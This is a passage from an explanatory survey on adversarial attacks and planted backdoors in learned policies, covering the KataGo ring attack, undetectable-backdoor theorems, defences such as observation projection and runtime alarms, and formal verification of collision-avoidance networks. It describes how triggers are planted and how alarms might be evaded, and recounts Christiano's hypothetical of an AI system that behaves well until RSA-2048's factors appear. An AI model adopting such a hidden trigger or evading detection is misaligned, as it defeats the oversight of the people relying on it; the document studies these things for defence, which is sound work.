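Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tried this on simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The runner had learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of time steps. The team froze the runner's policy, which made it part of the blocker's environment, and trained a new blocker by ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for winning. The attacker could observe the runner's actions but not its weights.

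The new blocker was trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting pose. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner observed. But unfamiliar observations alone were not enough to defeat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. A tester who tried only these opponents would have concluded that the runner was robust.

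The attack did not always work as well. In a sumo game, where falling over loses immediately, the adversary beat one of three victims in most games but did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. It also performed poorly in a version with four-legged robots, which have fewer joint positions for it to vary.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, the new adversary won at least as often as the first, but by tripping the runner. They considered this partial progress because the retrained runner no longer fell merely from seeing its opponent. These robots were less capable than humans, so their weakness might have reflected a general lack of skill.

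### A ring of stones

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

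KataGo's neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before moving, the program uses the network to explore a tree of possible continuations. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V(c) is the network's average evaluation of the positions explored after c, and π(c) is the probability it gives to c. S is the number of positions explored so far from a given point in the tree, and α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Each pass through the tree is one visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

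The adversary began as a small network with random weights. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search worked like KataGo's, except that on KataGo's turns it drew the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. This required grey-box access, meaning the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it first trained against an early version of KataGo. As it improved, it faced stronger versions, and then versions that searched more.

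A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A human might also have passed in those positions, thinking the game was won, but KataGo had trained under the scoring rules that counted the game as a loss. The team then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They next trained a new adversary against the patched program.

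The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, while other adversary stones close in on the ring from outside. Even an amateur would see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo instead plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

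This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version with 4,096 visits. It still won 82% of games against a million visits and 72% against ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The extra computation probably helps so slowly because the search formula directs visits towards moves that the network already favours, and the network misjudges the ring.

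The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can use its strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Other people have used the strategy to beat both, as well as FineArt and Sai.

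KataGo's developer explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the attack. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but rings are rare in it, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also come in an enormous number of variations, differing for example in size, the state of the group inside and how many empty points each group has left. An adversary tends to settle on the first variation that works, so researchers learn little from one successful attack about how many others exist.

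### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network. The retrained adversary won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

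In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others. The table shows how adversaries trained against each network performed. The compute column gives the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the network it attacked. Wang and colleagues put this figure at 14% for the original attack, but a newer, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers it to 10%.

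| Network attacked | Adversary | Adversary's win rate (network's visits per move) | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New ring attack | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | New ring attack | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
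| After nine rounds of defence | Ninth-round adversary | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Training on attack positions reliably stopped the attacks it covered. After KataGo's developer added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero. But the next successful adversary was trained from an existing one with only 293 more days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

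In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed dead survives. According to the developer's comment, similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, but the rule almost never matters in them, and changing the rule does not change the network's predictions. Here the shape is familiar and only its combination with the rule is rare. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

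For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the updated network. Every version of the network learned to win more than 95% of games, though seldom all of them, against the adversary it had trained against, at 256 visits. But the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using another ring with a smaller group inside. Humans can handle these variations equally easily, but the network did not generalise from one to the next.

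The rounds did provide some protection. A separately trained adversary, which had never seen the intermediate versions, found a ring attack that worked at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, and its progress then stalled. The stall is weak evidence of safety, because the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred days of computing before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against large searches. The ninth-round adversary had also already beaten the same network at high visit counts. The rounds left the network weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them when both used 4,096 visits.

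The nine adversaries took 5,114 processor-days to train and the nine defences only 282, so a way of finding attacks with less computation would allow many more rounds.

The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a ring that stretches across much of it, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program that played at about the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and further training produced the 78% in the table, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. The 467% is so high because the transformer had received little training. The extra training for the attack used less compute than the transformer's own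 training.

### Results since then

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network and reports that the average probability of falling to the ring attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Tseng and colleagues describe this as a test on a set of positions from the original attack. The earlier repairs also did well against known attacks and failed only once an adversary had trained against them, so this result may be a poor guide to how the network would do against new ones.

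KataGo has itself since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a commercial analysis service, reports that the new networks play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary, and the evidence about the earlier transformer gives little reason to assume that the new ones are safe.

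Research on other tasks has addressed the difficulty of producing good attacks. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, argues that an attacker rewarded only for reducing the victim's reward may stop improving, and that the victim then overfits to weak attacks. It rewards the attacker for causing safety failures instead. Some of the Go adversaries were also weak, with those from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds doing poorly against the networks they were supposed to beat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches directly for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker. This is faster, but an opponent may not be able to bring about the situations it finds.

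### How far the result carries

Wang and colleagues conclude that superhuman average strength gives no assurance about the worst case. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage and said afterwards that he could not be confident of doing so consistently. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten an earlier KataGo while giving it nine stones. The versions differ, but an eleven-stone difference is far more than ordinary playing strength could explain. The failure was also plainly avoidable, since an amateur taking over at the right moment could have saved the ring.

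One objection is that the adversary could query a frozen copy of the victim without limit, whereas an operator can keep a network private, restrict queries or update it during an attack. These measures make an attack harder to discover, but Pelrine's games show that using one afterwards requires no access to the network. Freezing the victim is also realistic in some applications. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults.

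A stronger objection is that the 97% win rate does not estimate how often KataGo fails in ordinary use. KataGo was publicly available from 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and analysed games with it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. The probability of such users reaching a losing ring was evidently tiny. The win rate becomes relevant when somebody gains from the failure and can influence the inputs, as an intruder on a computer network can.

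It is less clear whether other kinds of AI system share the weakness. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to make robust, because an opponent has few options on each turn and the programs train against an opponent from the start. In self-play, however, that opponent has the same blind spots as the program. They consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness but do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning. If self-play is the cause, systems trained in other ways might not have the weakness, and training against a varied population of opponents might remove it. Tseng and colleagues suggest such training as a next step but did not test it.

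## Policies with a planted trigger

Whoever trains or alters a policy can deliberately create a region of inputs where it behaves harmfully. The positions that defeat Go programs, by contrast, were an undesigned by-product of self-play. A trigger is an input pattern that switches a policy to behaviour it does not otherwise show, and a policy with a planted trigger is called backdoored. The cruise control with the extra tanh unit would be backdoored if somebody had added the unit on purpose.

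Training is expensive, so many users run policies that others have trained, and whoever trained them may have planted a trigger. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a downloaded driving policy that drives normally until somebody puts a special sticker in the camera's view. The attacker can choose a trigger that the user's tests will miss, so the user can't detect the backdoor by running more tests of the same kind.

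### Three gaps between testing and deployment

The simplest gap in testing is a feature that the tests leave out, like the unsafe cut-ins missing from the cruise control's simulator. The tester can close this gap by adding the feature, but only if they think of it.

A feature may also occur in testing but be much more common in deployment. Suppose a type of road marking appears in one test episode in 100,000 but in one real journey in 100, because the test routes come from a different region. A tester who runs 10,000 episodes has a 90% chance of never seeing the marking, while it will appear in about 100 of 10,000 real journeys. Importance sampling could correct for this, but only if the tester knew which feature to sample more often.

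The gap between testing and deployment is widest when the trigger is a signal that someone sends. Past deployment data can't be used to estimate the signal's probability, which may be zero until the day of the attack. Trying every possible signal is impractical even when the signals are short. There are about 10³⁰ possible patterns of 100 on-off elements, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

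### A trigger that no practical test contains

Paul Christiano's example of a trigger uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. It was published as a factoring challenge, and nobody has announced the factors. A policy could behave well until its input contains them, and then do harm. It can recognise the factors without knowing them in advance by multiplying any two numbers it sees and comparing the result with RSA-2048. In Christiano's version, the AI system adopts this rule itself, without an outside attacker, and its good behaviour ends once people have enough computing power to factor the number.

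Random inputs will not contain the factors of RSA-2048. If each is 1,024 bits long, a random string of that length is one of them with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Any practical way of choosing test inputs that gave the factors more than a negligible probability would also be a practical way to factor RSA-2048, and nobody knows one. For example, if a tester could generate inputs that included the factors once in a billion draws, the tester could find them by generating a few billion inputs and multiplying out the candidates.

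Failure search has the same problem. The adversary that attacked the truck could measure how close each attempt came to a collision, but this policy behaves equally well after every wrong pair of numbers, so a search cannot tell whether it is getting closer to the trigger. Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes from a network's weights, discussed later, does not help if the estimate is still for a distribution in which the factors almost never occur. However, the weights must implement the multiplication and comparison, which someone inspecting them might notice.

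### When inspection fails too

Inspection can't be relied on in general to find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one, where efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Backdoored inputs must therefore have vanishing probability under the ordinary data distribution, since otherwise a simple accuracy test would expose them.

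Their first result applies to any classifier, provided the user can only submit inputs and see outputs. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Like the factors of RSA-2048, the trigger is easy to recognise and hard to produce, but the attacker already has the key needed to produce it. A user who can read the weights might still find the part that checks signatures.

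Another result covers users who have all the weights and the training data, for certain networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn at random. If the network has cosine units, an efficient method for detecting whether a trigger was planted could be converted into an efficient solution to certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If the network has ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the method could be converted into an efficient way to find a hidden, fully connected group in a large random graph.

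The company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the bank demands proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the bank could still receive a backdoored classifier unless it also supplies or verifies the random numbers.

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but a given backdoor may still be detectable. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the cosine construction can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage.

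Their own result covers a class of deep networks and gives the key's owner a provable advantage under standard cryptographic assumptions. The key reveals pairs of very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output, so a dangerous input could, for example, be hidden behind a harmless result. The honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would help little in telling them apart. But the theorem applies only if the first layer compresses the input at random and stays fixed during training, and if there are limits on how sharply the later layers can respond. The remaining statistical difference shrinks roughly with the square root of the compression ratio. If the first layer reduced 10,000 inputs to 100 numbers, the bound on a detector's advantage would be around 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

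Neither paper studies control policies, but a policy that chooses between two actions is mathematically a classifier, so there is no reason to expect policies to be easier to inspect than other classifiers.

### Projecting the trigger away

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. The defence of Bharti and colleagues filters the policy's observations and works the same way whether or not the policy has a backdoor. The user does not need to access the weights or retrain the policy, but must run it for a while in an environment that is certain to contain no triggers, such as a closed test track.

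In their model, an observation is a list of D numbers. An attacker adds a trigger to this list, so the policy acts on a false observation while the true state stays the same. One false observation can be enough to cause a lasting loss of reward. In their toy example, the correct first move earns no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. The trigger makes the agent take an immediate reward of 1 instead, after which it can no longer reach the better path.

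The defence relies on the observations in clean runs, which often vary in only some directions. Suppose a policy receives a car's speed, the gap ahead and a third number that is always zero in clean runs. All clean observations then lie in a plane inside a three-dimensional space. If a trigger changes only the third number, setting that number back to zero removes the trigger and leaves the speed and gap unchanged.

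To find such directions in general, the user collects observations from n clean episodes, assumed for simplicity to average zero, and computes their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an observation vary together. The matrix's eigenvectors are directions in the space of observations, and each one's eigenvalue λ measures the variation along it. The d directions with the most variation span the safe subspace. In deployment, the user projects every observation onto this subspace, keeping its components along those d directions and deleting the rest.

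The central assumption is that the attacker can add triggers only in the remaining D − d directions. If P is the exact projection, s the true observation and t the trigger, then Pt = 0, so

P(s + t) = Ps + Pt = Ps.

The policy therefore receives the same input with or without the trigger. The proof also assumes that the policy's action probabilities change by at most L times the change in its input, and that triggered observations are not too large on average.

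Two errors remain. Projection deletes any useful information that lay outside the safe subspace, and the user can only estimate the subspace from a limited number of clean runs. The theorem bounds the resulting loss in value, which is the total reward with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late harm count for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability the loss is at most

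L√(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) / (1 − γ)² + ε,

provided the number of clean episodes is of order

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

The number of clean episodes needed grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). A wrong action can reduce future reward by up to 1/(1 − γ), and the discounted number of steps at which the policy can go wrong is also 1/(1 − γ), so an error in the estimated projection is multiplied by up to 1/(1 − γ)². That error shrinks only with the square root of the number of clean episodes, so the number needed to keep the loss below ε grows with the square of this multiplier.

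Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴ from 10⁴ to 10⁸, so the bound on clean episodes is multiplied by 10,000. Part of this increase comes from holding the accepted loss ε fixed while the largest possible value rises from 10 to 100. If ε is instead set to 1% of the largest possible value in each case, the bound is multiplied by 100. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it provides no guarantee for an agent that values distant rewards as much as immediate ones.

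More clean runs do not reduce the first term of the loss. That term is zero if clean observations never vary outside the safe subspace. Otherwise it also grows with γ. When γ is 0.99, the term reaches the largest possible value of 100 once L times the square root reaches 0.01, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

The short form of the bound also omits several factors. The full bound is proportional to d and L², and inversely proportional to the square of the gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1}. If directions just inside and just outside the safe subspace vary by similar amounts, the user needs many more runs to separate them.

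### What the projection lets through

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy observed 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger changed one that is always zero in normal play. The triggered agent walked up to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. In Breakout, a small square in the corner of the image made the agent stop moving. The defence restored normal scores in both games, using no more than about two dozen clean samples in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout.

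These numbers are far below the theoretical requirement. A Breakout observation has 28,224 values, so with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and all omitted factors set to 1, the bound would require almost three trillion clean episodes. Meeting the bound is sufficient but evidently not necessary in these games. The safe subspace for Breakout had about 20,000 dimensions, and n observations span at most n directions, so the user needed at least that many clean observations to recover it in full.

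The user also has to choose d. If it is too small, the projection deletes information the agent needs, and if it is too large, the trigger can get through. Bharti and colleagues set d just before a sharp drop in the variation, which worked in their games, but other tasks may have no such drop.

More recent results on mobile radio networks are also good when the central assumption holds. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the projection to agents that control parts of such a network and reports recovering 100% of the lost return with as few as eight clean observations.

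The defence fails when the trigger lies within the safe subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) showed this in Breakout with a trigger that resembles ordinary game content. The projection did not remove the trigger, so the agent still reacted to it. Changing how the subspace is estimated cannot solve this problem, because any linear projection leaves unchanged whatever lies in the directions it keeps.

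A trigger can also lie in the safe subspace and still be unlike any earlier input. The altered cruise control, for example, reacts to closing speeds above 25 metres per second. Closing speed is the difference between two speeds that vary constantly in normal traffic, so the projection would keep the directions along which it changes. The values that set off the trigger are just larger than usual. A policy could also react to a combination of familiar features that never occur together. The projection removes only unfamiliar directions, so some rare inputs would pass through it.

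### Using the policy's good behaviour elsewhere

Smoothing is another way to disable a backdoor without finding it. The user runs the classifier on several copies of an input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs, so a very small change to the input has little effect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works against triggers much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and stronger noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that further training may not help, because an attacker can build a network whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

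Smoothing can also fail when an attacker corrupts the whole neighbourhood of an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, therefore query the model at points that may lie far from the input. Suppose the correct output is always twice the input, and an attacker has corrupted the model for every input between 4 and 6. Averaging the outputs near 5 gives a corrupted answer. But if the model returns 2 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 3, a straight line through these points gives the correct answer of 10 for an input of 5.

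When the input has many dimensions, the method draws many pairs of points, each pair lying on a line with the input being evaluated. Each point, taken separately, follows the ordinary input distribution, and the user can check that the model is usually accurate on that distribution. The method extrapolates from each pair to the input and takes the median of the results, so a few corrupted points have little effect. The error can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the number of queries stays the same.

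The guarantee holds however the attacker built the model, provided that the model is accurate on average and the correct answers follow a suitable simple rule. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* covers rules that are close to linear or polynomial, as well as a class that includes shallow decision trees, each under a known distribution of inputs. As far as anyone knows, the best action in traffic or in Go follows no such rule. A policy's actions also change which observations it receives, so its input distribution is harder to determine than a loan classifier's.

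The repaired model also only has to behave almost like one from a clean source. The method can stop an attacker from choosing where the errors lie, but it doesn't remove errors that honest training would also have produced.

### Watching for the trigger during a run

If a trigger survives all of this, the user may still notice when somebody activates it. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) try to flag each triggered time step while the agent is running. Their defender sees the agent's observations and actions but not its weights, and has access to a clean environment. They train a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction, on 20,000 episodes recorded in that environment. The uncertainty is usually lower for behaviour similar to those episodes than for unfamiliar behaviour, so it can serve as an alarm score.

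The model was designed to process whole episodes, but an alarm has to sound before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore join the current episode so far to the later parts of recorded episodes. They compute the uncertainty at the current step for many of these combinations and average the middle half of the values. Detection was best with more than 64 combinations.

The detection method was tested on three Atari games, where the trigger was a small patch in the image, and four two-player games, where it was a sequence of moves by the opponent. The reported measure is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

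| Method | Image triggers | Opponent's moves | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard, learned backdoor | 0.856 | 0.859 | None |
| STRIP, learned backdoor | 0.900 | Not tested | The policy's action probabilities |
| SHINE, learned backdoor | 0.819 | 0.796 | The complete episode |
| PolicyGuard, hard-coded backdoor | 0.868 | 0.878 | None |
| STRIP, hard-coded backdoor | 0.482 | Not tested | The policy's action probabilities |
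| SHINE, hard-coded backdoor | 0.826 | 0.810 | The complete episode |

A hard-coded backdoor is a separate harmful policy that takes over when the trigger appears. STRIP, an earlier method designed for image classifiers, did better than PolicyGuard on learned image triggers but no better than guessing on hard-coded ones. SHINE worked on both, but only after the episode had ended, too late to prevent the harm.

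These scores are too low for an automatic emergency stop. Guo and Huang report that, against a newer attack on two of the Atari games, the method caught 75% and 80% of triggered steps and raised a false alarm on about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms. Their test data contained equal numbers of normal and triggered steps, but triggered steps would be much rarer in real use. If one step in 1,000 were triggered, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine.

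The method also can't distinguish a trigger from a harmless but unfamiliar situation, since both raise the uncertainty. Detection dropped sharply when Guo and Huang added enough random noise to the observations, and a change in weather or equipment might have a similar effect.

An attacker who knows about the alarm could try to make the harmful behaviour look normal. Guo and Huang simulated this in two of the two-player games. The trigger did not work after moderate tampering during training. Heavier tampering made it work, but the agent then played noticeably worse when the trigger was absent, and its uncertainty rose well above normal. These results are encouraging, but they cover one evasion strategy in two games, and another might evade the alarm more successfully.

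## Small neural controllers: proving that no harmful region can be reached

A proof can rule out a rare harmful region that tests and alarms might miss. In formal verification, researchers combine a policy's network with a mathematical model of the environment and try to prove that no run of the combined system ends in harm. They have developed many of the methods on a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

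### Proofs about a single output

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so developers of an early prototype trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

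Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests leave gaps between the sampled inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved statements about whole ranges of inputs. A ReLU unit is either active, and passes its input through unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in a range produces a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Reluplex starts without fixing the state of any unit, lets its trial solution break the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when a unit keeps breaking the rule after repeated repairs. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often deduce the states of all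 the others.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the intruder directly ahead. After more than four days of computing, they had proved another property, about distant and much slower intruders, for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. One search found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table.

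### From one output to a whole flight

A network that always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead can still advise it too late, or reverse it a few seconds later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They defined harm as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet between the aircraft with no vertical separation.

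Their method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs, so the verifier can run the network on each one that matters. It starts from the collision states and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are still out of range, more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete path to a collision. If it runs out of earlier states first, the rounded system is safe for encounters of any length.

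The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and the same starting states also led to collisions when the original networks were used without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction, but the network's input jumps, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

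They also ran random simulations for comparison. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million encounters contained an average of only 0.07 collisions, so a tester running that many would have had a 93% chance of seeing none. In 150 million such encounters, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found one at 964. (The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, so they do not estimate the collision rate in real air traffic.)

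Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, but an operator could deploy the rounded version instead. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. In that time, the distance between two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each shrinks by 2,400 feet, so they could cross the entire 1,000-foot danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

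### Following sets of states forwards

Many verifiers instead work forwards, using a method called reachability analysis. They start with the set R₀ of possible starting states, compute the set R₁ of all states the system can reach in one step, and repeat this up to some horizon T. If none of these sets contains a harmful state, the system is safe for T steps. This result covers every disturbance the model permits, however improbable.

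The exact sets soon become complicated, because a network can respond differently in different parts of a set. With five possible outputs per step, ten steps allow almost ten million sequences of advice. Verifiers therefore usually replace each set with an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no harmful states, neither does the exact one. But the larger set may include harmful states that the system can't reach, so a failed proof doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

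A verifier's overestimate of the reachable range can grow at every step. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane and the policy moves it by u = −0.5x, which halves the distance. If x lies between −1 and 1, it will lie between −0.5 and 0.5 a step later. A crude verifier might record only that x is between −1 and 1 and that u is between −0.5 and 0.5, without recording which movement goes with which position. It would then compute a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next x. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58.

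Better verifiers track more of these relationships or divide the starting set into small pieces, but both methods take more computation. Bak and Tran cite a forward analysis of a simplified version of the collision-avoidance system, with both speeds fixed, that used 74 million pieces and took 227 processor-hours. Their backward search, using the larger networks at the same fixed speeds, took about a minute.

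### Invariants

A verifier can avoid following the system step by step if it finds an invariant, which is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

1. S contains every starting state.
2. S contains no harmful state.
3. From any state in S, the policy's action leads to another state in S, whatever disturbance the model allows.

The system starts in S and no step can take it out, so it stays there forever. The verifier only has to check one step, so over-approximation cannot accumulate. The difficulty is finding a suitable S.

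If wind pushes the car by up to 0.1 metres in either direction, its next position is x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is the push. The car starts at the centre, and harm means being more than 1 metre from the centre. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is an invariant, because even from its edge the car's next position is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 metres from the centre.

Now suppose a learned policy steers this way everywhere except in a sliver 10⁻⁷ metres wide just above x = 0.1, where it moves the car 2 metres outwards. If w is equally likely to take any value in its range, the car will be in the sliver on about one step in 4 million. A test of 100,000 steps would have a 97.5% chance of missing it. A car taking one step per second would leave its lane after about 46 days on average.

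The third condition fails because the sliver lies in S but the car's next position from there does not. The sliver's width doesn't affect this check, but the result of a bounded check would depend on how many steps it covers. From the centre, the car can enter the sliver on its second step at the earliest, so a proof covering two steps would succeed and one covering three would fail.

If the sliver were at x = 0.3 instead, the invariant would still hold, because the car could never get there. This depends on the limit on the wind, since a single push of 0.2 metres when the car is at the edge of the interval would take it to 0.3.

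Real vehicles move continuously, according to differential equations. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a formal logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A control envelope is a rule stating which actions are allowed in each state. With invariants, a verifier can use this logic to prove that an envelope keeps a system safe for unlimited time, even when the equations have no explicit solution. If the network's action lies within the envelope in every state of the invariant, the same guarantee covers the network. Whether the network meets this condition is again a question about single outputs, which is the kind that Katz and colleagues could answer.

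### When disturbances have no limit

If the wind follows a normal distribution, any push is possible and no bounded interval meets the third condition. A verifier can still try to bound the probability of ever reaching harm. It needs a function V that assigns a number to each state. V must never be negative, must be at least 1 on every harmful state, and must not rise in expectation: from any harmless state, the average value of V after one step is at most its current value. Then

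P(the system ever reaches harm) ≤ V(x₀),

where x₀ is the starting state.

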